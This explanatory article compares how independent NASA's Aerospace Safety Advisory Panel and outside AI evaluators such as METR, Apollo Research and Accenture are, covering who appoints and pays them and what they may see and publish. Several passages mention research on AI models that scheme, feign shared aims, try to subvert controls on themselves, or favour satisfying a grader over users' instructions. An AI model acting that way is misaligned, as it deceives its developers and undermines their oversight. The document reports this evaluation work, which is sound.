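# Independence and conflicts of interest of external reviewers of AI and spaceflight programs

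## Who reviews spaceflight and AI programs from outside

An external reviewer judges the safety of a program without being part of its management. American spaceflight has had one since the 1960s, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises Congress and the head of NASA. Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, adopted the practice more recently. They contract with outside organizations to test their models or examine their safety practices. In both fields, the reviewer gets much of its information from the organization under review, which also has some say over who the reviewer is and how it works.

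Congress created the Panel after the Apollo 1 fire of January 1967, which killed three astronauts in their capsule during a ground test. NASA appointed its own review board to investigate the fire. *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the lunar spacecraft, describes accusations that the agency could not investigate itself impartially. According to *Moonport*, a history of the launch facilities, Senator Charles Percy and Representative Donald Rumsfeld took a particular interest in the board's lack of investigators from outside government. On June 28, the House of Representatives voted 239 to 157 to send NASA's authorization bill back with instructions to add a safety panel, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. Section 6 of the U.S. Congress' *National Aeronautics and Space Administration Authorization Act, 1968* (1967) established the Panel to review the safety studies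 and operations plans referred to it, and to advise NASA's head, the Administrator, on hazards and the adequacy of safety standards. The act named no other recipient for that advice. Congress made itself a recipient too after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. NASA (2003) noted that eleven of the Panel's members and consultants resigned in the wake of that accident.

In a normal year, members of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel hold fact-finding sessions at NASA's centers and its contractors' sites and prioritize crewed flights, according to NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (ASAP)*. NASA's *Charter of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel* provides for about four full meetings a year and immediate reports on urgent matters. In its public annual report for 2025, summarized by NASA (2026), the Panel traced the agency's biggest challenges to interconnected pressures on its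 workforce, acquisition, technical authority and budgets, and to the growing complexity of human spaceflight. The Panel only advises and cannot ground a spacecraft or stop a launch. A task force that examined the shuttle program in 2002 concluded that NASA had no truly independent safety function with the authority to halt a critical part of a mission, a concern the Columbia Accident Investigation Board endorsed in its *Report Volume I* (2003).

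### The AI evaluators

Several kinds of organization review AI programs from outside, rather than a single body like the Panel. One of the main differences between them is who funds them.

METR (pronounced "meter") is a nonprofit that studies AI agents, which are models that carry out computer tasks by themselves, to learn whether developers are on track to lose control of them. It has historically measured what agents can do. More recently, it has also studied whether agents might take actions no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain those actions. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Donations fund most of its work. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, but it makes considerable use of free access to their models.

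Other evaluators operate commercially, charging for tests or selling tools. Apollo Research, which studies scheming (when a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend), markets a monitoring product called Watcher alongside its evaluations.

Consultancies have also begun reviewing AI programs. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) names Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to lead the work. Faculty will deliberately attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developer intends) and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, which gives it practical knowledge of how customers use the technology and a commercial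 stake in their continuing to buy it. Anthropic is paying Accenture, although it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

Governments run their own evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Department of Commerce. Public money pays their staff, so developers have no fees to withhold, but both have needed developers' cooperation to get access to models before release. Government and nonprofit evaluators are not fully separate, since METR lists the UK institute among its funders.

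The work evaluators do for developers has changed quickly. Until recently, they often tested the final version of a model shortly before public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo objects that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is still using the model internally, long before outsiders can test it.

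Newer engagements last longer and often take place in the developer's offices. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside participants. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six people have four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. They will ask whether training rewards such behavior, whether tests can draw it out, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower, six-week check of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behavior such as deception.

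An engagement usually produces written findings for the developer and, in some form, for the public. OpenAI has also agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This matters because readers cannot judge how much to trust a reassuring result unless they know what the evaluator was unable to examine.

Developers then decide what to do with the findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, of which the study classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard. Of the 179 that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no public record of a specific and proportionate company response,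 such as a change to the model or a new safeguard credited to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211, and only one of those cases involved binding action. A company may fix a problem without announcing the fix or without crediting the evaluator, so the 86% measures public accountability more than neglect. Still, most evaluators, much like the Panel, appear able to report a hazard but not to decide whether anyone acts on it.

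### Four kinds of independence

NASA and the developers both describe their reviewers as independent, which can mean at least four things. Independence of appointment means that the organization under review does not choose the reviewer and cannot remove it. Independence of money means that the reviewer's income comes from somewhere else, or at least does not depend on its findings. Independence of information means that the reviewer can get the evidence it thinks it needs, not just what the organization selects. Independence of publication means that the reviewer decides what to disclose and when.

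Most AI evaluators fall short on several of these. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers who share non-public information typically do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such assessments. Even when a developer publicly promises broad access, it still decides the details. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would grant outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot program appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

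The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets separate conditions on money, information and publication. Under its terms, developers would not own or govern their evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. Evaluators would have access equivalent to that of a developer's own highly privileged employees, with exceptions for the data of customers and other third parties. They would have the final say over wording and conclusions, and would publish their findings subject only to a time-limited process for removing certain sensitive details. The letter sets no condition on who appoints evaluators, but assumes that developers will and calls for them to choose more than one.

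Developers' own definitions of independence can be narrower. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm as large as Accenture could plausibly meet that test while accepting Anthropic's fee, since it need not depend on one client's payments. The individual partners who run the account might not feel as independent.

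A safety office can be organizationally separate from the programs it checks and still depend on them for funding. When Congress created the Panel, it also required NASA to set up safety offices of this kind at its headquarters and human spaceflight centers, and the programs funded them. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, judged the centers' safety offices not entirely independent for this reason. NASA did not centralize the funding in response, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same problems thirteen years later. These offices were internal, so the comparison with external reviewers is imperfect. METR has roughly the opposite difficulty. It takes no money from developers, but it cannot examine an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access.

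### Conflicts of interest

A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal stake that could sway a reviewer's judgment. Saying that a reviewer has a conflict does not accuse them of misconduct, since a scrupulous person can have one, disclose it and still judge fairly.

Reviewers without conflicts of interest are hard to find in a small field. A former chairman of the Panel recalls in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Carroll H. Dunn* that when NASA Administrator James Webb had to appoint the first Panel, he could hardly find anyone with experience of large projects who did not already work for NASA or a major contractor, because all of the aerospace companies were working on the space program. Webb turned to the Army's Chief of Engineers, who suggested Dunn, and the search ended with him. But the Corps had built facilities for NASA, so Dunn's own organization also had ties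 to the agency.

AI evaluators come from a similarly close circle. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR had people on that investigation, and its spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the work had ended. If so, the investigator did not have that stake in OpenAI during the investigation, but would have it in any later review of the company. This implies nothing about the quality of the completed investigation.

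A reviewer can be biased, meaning that their judgment actually leans one way, without having a stake in the outcome. Curi also notes that critics have singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with limited resources. Many of its members regard advanced AI as a grave danger. Sharing that view does not by itself give an evaluator anything to gain from clearing a developer. If it distorts the evaluator's judgment, that is a bias, probably toward overstating the danger.

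Incompetence is a lack of the skill or knowledge a review requires, and a mistaken verdict does not prove it. In 1996 the Panel reviewed a contract that gave a single private company much of the shuttle's operation, including safety work, and concluded that the streamlining had not inadvertently created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, a NASA-chartered team warned that the desire to cut costs was eroding the program's ability to manage risk. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board remarked that the Panel's passing grades had "proved temporary", but it alleged no conflict of interest. It also acknowledged that the contract's effects were not apparent at first, so the Panel may have judged sensibly on the evidence it had.

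Disclosure or recusal (stepping aside from the matter) can deal with a conflict of interest, but neither helps when all the reviewers share one outlook or when none of them understands the hardware.

By the four measures of independence, the Panel is least independent at the start of a review, because the Administrator appoints its members and NASA pays its costs, and most independent at the end, when its report goes to Congress and the public. An evaluator under contract can refuse a developer's money and still depend on the developer in the other three ways.

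| Kind of independence | The Panel | An evaluator under contract to a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The NASA Administrator appoints the members | The developer chooses the evaluator |
| Money | NASA provides the budget and staff | Varies: METR lives mainly on donations, while Anthropic pays Accenture |
| Information | Members visit NASA and contractor sites; a NASA employee approves meeting agendas | The contract sets what the evaluator may see, and for how long |
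| Publication | The annual report is public and also goes to Congress | The contract sets what the evaluator may publish, and when |

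## Choosing the reviewers and protecting their terms

The NASA Administrator is responsible for the agency's programs and also appoints every member of the Panel that reviews them. Congress has kept this arrangement since 1967, with a few limits on whom the Administrator may appoint and for how long. AI developers have fewer limits on their choice of evaluators, and they usually also decide what is reviewed and when.

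### The Panel's statute and charter

The Panel's statute is now 51 U.S.C. 31101, but OpenJurist reproduces it under its former number, as *42 USC 2477*. Under that text, the Administrator appoints at most nine members to six-year terms, and no more than four may be NASA officers or employees. The members choose their own chairman. The statute sets no qualifications for membership and no grounds for removal.

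Six years is longer than most Administrators stay in office, so a member can usually expect to outlast the person who appointed them. This gives the member some freedom to say unwelcome things, but they could still be removed before the term ends. In American law, the power to appoint normally includes the power to remove unless a statute restricts it, and this statute does not.

The limit of four NASA employees also does not ensure that they are a minority, because the Panel has a maximum of nine members but no minimum. Four would be a majority on a Panel of seven. An older NASA charter, undated but apparently written before the Columbia accident, forbade NASA employees to form a majority of the Panel and its consultants at any time. The charter that NASA signed in 2023 keeps the limit of four but drops this rule. It calls for experts from industry, academia and other government agencies,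 and does not exclude former NASA employees or people from NASA's contractors. Most members serve as special government employees, who hold temporary federal appointments of at most 130 days in any 365 and must obey federal ethics law.

The charter expires after two years unless the Administrator renews it, and another NASA version of the charter also lets the Administrator terminate it early. An Administrator could not lawfully abolish the Panel this way, because a statute requires it to exist. However, the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law on groups that advise federal agencies, bars such a committee from acting without a current charter on file. An Administrator could therefore stop the Panel's work for a while, without dismissing anyone, by not renewing the charter. The 2023 charter was due for renewal in 2025, and the Panel was still reporting in 2026.

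The same act calls for provisions to ensure that the appointing authority does not inappropriately influence a committee's advice and that the advice reflects the committee's independent judgment. It does not define "inappropriately". An Administrator who dictated a finding would surely violate this requirement. The requirement is much harder to apply to an Administrator who appoints people likely to agree with the agency, because the Panel's own statute tells the Administrator to choose its members.

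### The resignations of 2003

The whole Panel changed at once in late September 2003, when eleven members and consultants resigned a month after the Columbia Accident Investigation Board published its report. The Panel had warned about shuttle safety before Columbia was lost, but the Board also noted the Panel's earlier passing grades. NASA gave no reason for the resignations when it announced the successors. Press reports at the time linked them to criticism from the Board and Congress that the Panel had been ineffective. There is no sign that the Administrator was punishing the members for a finding.

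Less than two months later, on November 18, Administrator Sean O'Keefe named nine new members under a new charter. One had sat on the Columbia board, another had advised it, and two belonged to the task group overseeing the shuttle's return to flight. NASA's head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, emphasized that none of the nine was a current or former employee or contractor of the agency, though the law would have allowed four employees. One of the nine, the retired admiral Walt Cantrell, had served on the earlier Panel.

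O'Keefe's choices were therefore more independent than the law required, but his charter gave the people he chose less protection. It cut their terms to two years, extendable to a maximum of six, which NASA explained as a way to stagger the terms and bring in fresh perspectives. A member who wanted to stay would need the Administrator's approval after only two years, which is hard to reconcile with a statute that provides for six-year terms. The older charter had given members six years, but the Administrator could reward a member by extending the term by up to six more at his discretion. The 2023 charter returned to six-year terms with no provision for extensions, so members have less to gain from the Administrator's favor.

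Staggered terms normally limit how quickly one person can remake the Panel. With nine members serving six years each, an Administrator fills an average of one and a half seats a year and needs more than three years to appoint a majority. The mass resignation let O'Keefe fill all nine seats in one autumn. He seems to have used the appointments to restore the Panel's credibility, but another Administrator could have used them to make the Panel less critical.

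Congress revised the statute two years later. Under the amended text, as published by OpenJurist, the Panel must also advise on NASA's management and safety culture and evaluate NASA's compliance with the Columbia board's recommendations. The Administrator still appoints the Panel's members.

### How developers choose

An AI evaluator works under a contract, sometimes for only a few weeks, rather than serving a term of office. The developer can also decide when to commission a review, whereas the Panel keeps to a regular schedule whether NASA's programs are going well or badly.

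Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, engage outside assessors at the times and depths they think will produce the most meaningful results. They may ask an assessor to confirm the company's own tests, examine the model with different methods, or supply expertise the company lacks. An assessor who reviews a company's written safety argument without testing the model may notice a weak inference but is unlikely to discover a new way around the model's safeguards, a limitation the Forum acknowledges. A developer can therefore limit what an assessor is able to find, deliberately or not, by commissioning this kind of review.

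Some models get no publicly known outside review. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the non-public evidence on that model's chemical and biological risks. Anthropic's own conclusion relied largely on subjective evidence, and the company had reduced confidence in it. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organization, had already done this kind of assessment for one of Anthropic's risk reports, so a suitable reviewer existed.

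In October 2026 Anthropic published four criteria for evaluators. The first is expertise, including an understanding of how tests can mislead, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. The second is independence, which the company defines in narrow financial and operational terms. The other two, as reported in a Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), are enough authority to assess the risks in substance and the freedom to publish observations and judgments. An evaluator can bring expertise and some independence, but only Anthropic can grant the authority and the freedom to publish, so those two criteria depend more on the contract than on the evaluator.

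Anthropic had also made its main choices before it published the criteria. It had announced its partnership with Accenture four weeks earlier, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had named METR in a September essay as an example of a suitable evaluator. METR and the third evaluator, SecureBio, specialize in the risks they examine, whereas Anthropic values Accenture for its experience with business users.

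Anthropic then places each evaluator in one of three tiers, with more information and stronger publication rights at the top. METR's six-person team is in the highest tier, and Anthropic's other partners have narrower terms. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and according to 春夏冬, Anthropic will consider giving it broader access once the review is finished. SecureBio therefore has something to gain from Anthropic while still deciding what to write. Neither SecureBio nor its readers can be certain that Anthropic will consider only the quality of the work, though Anthropic may intend to.

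Gyges (2026) makes a harsher criticism in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that Anthropic can revoke at its own discretion any authority METR has over it. This may be slightly too strong for the present arrangement, since METR's team works under an enforceable contract and breaking it would have consequences. But Anthropic needs no reason to let the contract expire, so the criticism is right about the long run.

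OpenAI assigned a subject to each of the four embedded assessors it named in November 2026. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. METR sets its own priorities within that run, according to OpenAI text quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This freedom is valuable, especially since METR may look for failures that OpenAI's own tests missed, but it does not extend to other runs.

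Goodfire's role is less like an external reviewer's. Its researchers will analyze the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's staff, who will use the results to make improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and he cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire declined. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns, but it is probably better counted as a consultant than as a fourth outside reviewer.

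OpenAI must also approve each staff member Transluce sends, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Security checks are reasonable for people who will see unreleased models. Screening for conflicts is more awkward, because it lets the company under review decide which reviewers' conflicts disqualify them. A company could use the same power to keep out a researcher known for criticizing it.

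### How honest reviewers can produce a biased record

An evaluator who depends on being invited back may soften the current report. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) invents a character who does this because he fears that anything less than a glowing evaluation will lose him both a job at the developer and future work. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for third-party evaluations, cannot remove this pressure. Real evaluators work under conditions that could create it. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not finalized the details, so Transluce will write its first report while the second engagement is still uncertain.

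Yet the published record can become biased even if every evaluator resists. Suppose there are 100 honest, competent evaluators, half lenient and half strict, because they use different methods and reasonably disagree about how much evidence safety requires. Half of a developer's models are sound and half are doubtful, and the developer knows which are which from unpublished tests. A lenient evaluator clears 95% of sound models and 65% of doubtful ones. A strict evaluator clears 65% of sound models and 15% of doubtful ones.

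If evaluators are assigned to models at random, lenient evaluators clear 80% of the models they review and strict ones clear 40%. Overall, 60% of the reviews are favorable.

Now the developer invites back only the evaluators whose first review was favorable. That leaves about 40 of the 50 lenient evaluators and 20 of the 50 strict ones. In the second round they see the same mixture of models. The lenient evaluators give 32 favorable reviews and the strict ones give 8, so 40 of the 60 reviews, or 67%, are favorable. If the developer repeats the process, 72% of the third-round reviews are favorable.

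The developer can get the same effect faster by choosing when to commission reviews. If it keeps all 100 evaluators but commissions reviews only for models it already believes to be sound, 80% of the reviews are favorable from the start. If it does both, the second-round evaluators clear 38 + 13 = 51 models out of 60, or 85%.

| Who reviews | Which models | Favorable reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All evaluators | Sound and doubtful | 60% |
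| Those whose first review was favorable | Sound and doubtful | 67% |
| All evaluators | Sound only | 80% |
| Those whose first review was favorable | Sound only | 85% |

No evaluator in this example changes a verdict or fears for the next contract. The developer may also be acting in good faith, since its staff might sincerely consider the strict evaluators unreasonable or might wait to invite outsiders until a model seems ready. Each review may be a fair account of the model it covers, but the public would be wrong to take the 85% as a measure of how the developer's models in general would fare with evaluators in general.

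The percentages are invented, and the real effect could be much smaller. Some evidence suggests that it isn't strong. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. Anthropic engaged METR again and later gave it the broadest access of any of its evaluators. Apollo Research worked with OpenAI on a study showing that, as training progresses, models can increasingly favor satisfying the grader over following users' instructions, and OpenAI invited Apollo back.

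These cases show that a critical finding does not always end a relationship. The selection effect could still exist, because it concerns averages, and even in the example a third of the second-round evaluators are strict. A developer also has a reason to keep a well-known critic, because approval from a demanding reviewer is more persuasive. METR is prominent enough that people would notice its absence, but a small evaluator whose first report was unfavorable might be dropped without anyone asking why.

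Outsiders could look for the effect if developers published a list of every review they commissioned, with each review's subject and dates and whether they used the evaluator again. The list would have to include reviews that ended early and models that received no review, because the published reports leave these out and cannot reveal the effect alone. If the evaluators who did not return had been harsher on average than those who did, that would be evidence of selection, though not proof, since a developer might also drop evaluators for poor work.

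### Other ways to choose

The smallest change would be to let developers keep choosing their evaluators but give those evaluators fixed terms, as NASA does with the Panel. An evaluator with a three-year contract, which the developer could end early only for misconduct, would have much less reason to fear losing the work over a critical report. Developers might accept this more readily than other reforms because they could still choose people they trust with their secrets. However, they could also still choose a lenient evaluator, and a secure term would not make it stricter. As the 2003 charter shows, a renewable term can also easily restore the pressure to please whoever decides on renewal. A long, nonrenewable term would work better, provided the evaluator did not hope for other business from the same developer.

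Alternatively, a developer could choose from a list approved by someone else. This would exclude unqualified evaluators, especially if an accrediting body checked their competence and independence. But it would do little to stop the developer from choosing lenient evaluators. Everyone in the numerical example is competent and could be on the list, so the developer could still pick the lenient half.

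Random assignment addresses the problem more directly, because reviewers can no longer win the next engagement with a favorable verdict. An experiment with pollution auditors in India included it among its reforms. Random assignment is harder in AI because it requires several candidates. The Frontier Model Forum notes that few organizations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of the most capable models, and those few specialize. Apollo investigates scheming and SecureBio investigates biological weapons, for example, so neither is a good substitute for the other. For some subjects there might be only one candidate. Random assignment would also not remove the bias from timing unless someone other than the developer decided which models to review.

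A government could appoint the evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners. The comparison fits their access but not their appointment, because a bank's regulator assigns its examiners and the bank cannot replace them with others it prefers. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their independence. Who appoints the evaluators under that proposal would be a good test of how closely it follows the banking model.

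A government that appoints evaluators may also prefer gentle ones if it wants its national AI industry to succeed or uses the models in its own military. The Panel has a similar problem, because the official who appoints its members runs the agency they review. The conflict arises when the reviewers' findings would embarrass the person who appoints them. Congress could reduce the conflict at NASA by naming some of the Panel's members itself, as it does for many advisory commissions.

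For AI, several appointing bodies may be safer than one. The AI Evaluator Forum wants each developer to have more than one evaluator, and asks developers to let the evaluators explain publicly where they disagree with one another and with the company's employees. Having several evaluators makes it harder to hide the strict ones, but it helps less if the developer picked them all.

Timing may be the easiest part of the selection effect to fix. A developer could commit in advance to an outside review before every major release, and at fixed intervals for models it uses only internally, whatever its own tests show. This would require no new appointing body and no larger pool of specialists, though the existing specialists would have more work. In the numerical example, it would reduce the share of favorable reviews from 85% to 67%, even if the developer still chose its favorite evaluators.

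## Paying the reviewers

Reviews on a fixed schedule would take away much of a developer's control over timing, but somebody would still have to pay for them. NASA pays for the Panel out of its own budget, but AI evaluators have no common funding arrangement.

### The Panel's daily rate

Serving on the Panel is occasional work. Under *Title 51* of the U.S. Code, members from outside the federal government earn a daily rate for each day they work, and members who already work for the government get no extra pay. The rate cannot exceed the daily equivalent of the highest salary for senior-level federal specialists. OPM, the federal personnel office, lists that salary in *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* (2026) as $228,000 a year in agencies with a certified performance appraisal system and $209,600 in the others.

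Dividing the salary by 2,087 working hours and multiplying by eight gives a daily rate, a formula that fits the figures in NIST's *2026 Expert and Consultant Daily Wages* (2026). The cap is then about $874 a day, or $803 if NASA has no certified system. A member who worked 25 days in 2026, enough for the four full meetings and a fair number of site visits, could earn at most $21,850, or $20,086 at the lower cap. NASA may pay less than the cap.

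An engineer or executive senior enough for the Panel can probably do without that money, so the threat of losing it is weak. Members would depend on the pay more if they worked more days. At 130 days, the legal limit for a special government employee, pay at the higher cap would come to $113,620 a year, which many people would hesitate to give up. A NASA employee calls the Panel's meetings, so the agency has some influence over how many days members work.

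NASA has more leverage over the Panel through the operating budget than through members' pay. In the charter, NASA estimates the Panel's operating costs at $700,000 a year, including up to two staff positions, technical report writing, travel and meeting logistics. Nine outside members working 25 days each at the higher cap would together earn $196,650. An Administrator who cut the operating budget would hardly affect any member's finances but could leave the Panel with fewer site visits and a less detailed report. The law entitles members to necessary travel expenses, but someone has to decide which trips are necessary.

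This arrangement is cheap because members mostly visit, read and ask questions, and most of them have other careers or pensions. AI evaluators have to design and run experiments on models that change every few months, so they need full-time specialists and a source of funding for their salaries.

### Refusing developers' money

METR pays its specialists mainly from donations. Its named supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI. METR cannot accept donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. A developer that dislikes one of METR's reports therefore cannot retaliate by cutting its income.

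METR has to compete with developers' salaries for staff, as elizabethbarnes explained on METR's behalf in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35 and thinks this is far too few to watch a company with thousands of employees. An evaluator that turns down the industry's money will probably stay small compared with the industry, however generous its donors are.

METR's free use of developers' models can be worth a lot of money, since developers normally charge by the token, a small unit of text. In March 2026, according to METR (2026), attackers stole a key to its general account with one developer and used about $600,000 worth of free credits over three weeks. METR missed the theft at first partly because its own experiments use so many tokens, and partly because it wasn't paying for them, so the account had no natural spending limit. The $600,000 doesn't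 include METR's own use, but that use must be substantial if a loss of this size could go unnoticed for weeks.

Gyges argues that tokens are worth cash, since they are the main thing developers sell, and that an organization accepting millions of dollars' worth of them is not independent. This seems right about only some of METR's free tokens. METR cannot test a developer's model without running it, and charging METR for this would be like charging a tax inspector to see the accounts. But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering, and these are a gift in kind, because METR would otherwise have to buy them or do less research.

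Free credits threaten METR's independence less than cash would. METR cannot pay salaries with them, and several developers provide them, so it could get by if one stopped. METR could reduce its dependence further by accepting free credits only for testing the models of the developer that supplies them, and buying the rest. It would cost less to publish the yearly value of the credits from each developer, so that readers could judge whether the amount matters.

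### Charging a fee

Apollo Research takes the opposite approach to METR. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that developers should pay evaluators fairly, and the company generally asks for market rates. It refuses any payment that depends on the results. It also refuses grants and investments, outside its evaluation contracts, from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Apollo presents this as its policy until the field develops better ways to fund evaluations.

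Charging developers has advantages. An evaluator that charges fees can hire more people and does not have to persuade a foundation every year that its work is worthwhile. If the developer pays a market price, neither side owes the other a favor, whereas an evaluator that works for free may feel grateful for access. Developers also have far more money than the donors who care about AI safety.

But fees add to the pressure to be invited back, and Apollo's ban on payment by results cannot remove that pressure. The danger depends on how much of an evaluator's revenue comes from one client. An evaluator that gets 5% of its revenue from each of twenty clients can afford to lose any one of them, but an evaluator that gets half from a single developer cannot afford to lose that developer. Because so few companies build the most capable models, an evaluator specializing in them will tend to depend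 heavily on each client. Apollo's monitoring product, Watcher, could reduce that dependence by bringing in customers who are not developers. It would add to the dependence if the developers under review bought it too, and Apollo's published rules on grants and investments do not mention product sales.

Readers could judge this more easily if evaluators published lists of their clients. The research organization Epoch AI does this in *Support Us*, which lists model evaluations for xAI in 2025, a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic in 2024, and a software engineering benchmark built for METR. As the METR project shows, a researcher can take no money from developers and still commission work from an organization that does. The list gives the purpose and year of each project, and it would be more useful if it also gave each client's share of revenue.

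Accenture's position is more complicated because it is Anthropic's customer as well as its paid reviewer. Stanciuc reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A report that Anthropic's models were unsafe could embarrass Accenture in front of its clients and raise questions about the tool its staff use every day.

A firm that writes much of its software with Claude Code would find it expensive to switch, so Accenture may fall short of the operational independence that Anthropic asks of evaluators. Accenture would also have trouble meeting the AI Evaluator Forum's condition on other significant business with the developer.

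The accounting firm Arthur Andersen was in a similar position when it audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. It overlooked signs of fraud before Enron collapsed. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, blame the firm's reluctance to upset a valuable client. Accenture has not behaved like this, and its team at Anthropic may be scrupulous. But if Accenture someday has to choose between a harsh finding and a good relationship with a major supplier, its clients and the public will have to take its word for how it chose. Anthropic might reduce the problem by having another evaluator check a sample of Accenture's work.

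Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. That is a fair defense of paying reviewers directly for now, but a weaker one for choosing a firm with so much other business at stake, since Anthropic could have paid a firm with less at stake.

### Donors with stakes in AI companies

METR's critics argue that refusing developers' money has only made the conflict of interest indirect, because philanthropists who support evaluators have also invested in developers. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, mapped the ties between AI companies, charities associated with effective altruism, and the twelve organizations in the AI Evaluator Forum. He found that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities start evaluators, and staff move freely among the companies, charities, and evaluators. He asks readers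 to imagine the same pattern with oil companies and the groups that monitor them.

Gyges traces a chain of funding from Anthropic's investors to METR. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest source of grants for nonprofit work on AI, and Gyges describes its main funders as investors in Anthropic. It funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut this tie, but adds that METR recently received $10 million from a program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving and RAND tacitly understood that the money would end up at METR, but admits to having no proof.

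Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and Coefficient Giving's main funder, invested early in Anthropic. So did Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and the principal donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund. METR names that fund's recommendations among its sources of support. These early investments do not establish what either man owns today. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. Such a transfer removes the donor's personal profit, but a charity that holds Anthropic shares will have more to give away when Anthropic does well, and the evaluators it supports may benefit.

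There are reasons to doubt that this affects METR's findings much. A donor would have to want a lenient report, and METR would have to sense this and fear losing enough money to change what it wrote. Someone who cared mainly about protecting an investment in Anthropic would be unlikely to pay people to look for dangers in Anthropic's models. METR also has many donors, but its public list does not give the amounts, so outsiders cannot tell whether a few supply most of the money.

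The people involved also have close ties. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job there had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants, but also no mechanism to prevent it from doing so. This conflict of interest calls for a safeguard but doesn't imply that anyone has done wrong.

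Dependence on a few large donors is probably a bigger problem for the field than for METR. If several evaluators rely on the same foundation, hiring more of them would protect against bias less than it seems to. A small evaluator with one dominant donor would also be more exposed to that donor's influence than METR is. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A modest fix would be to require evaluators to disclose their largest donors, the share of income each provides, and any stakes those donors are known to hold in AI developers.

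The test in METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a staff member's conflicts would trust an assessment materially less. METR could apply the same test to its donors.

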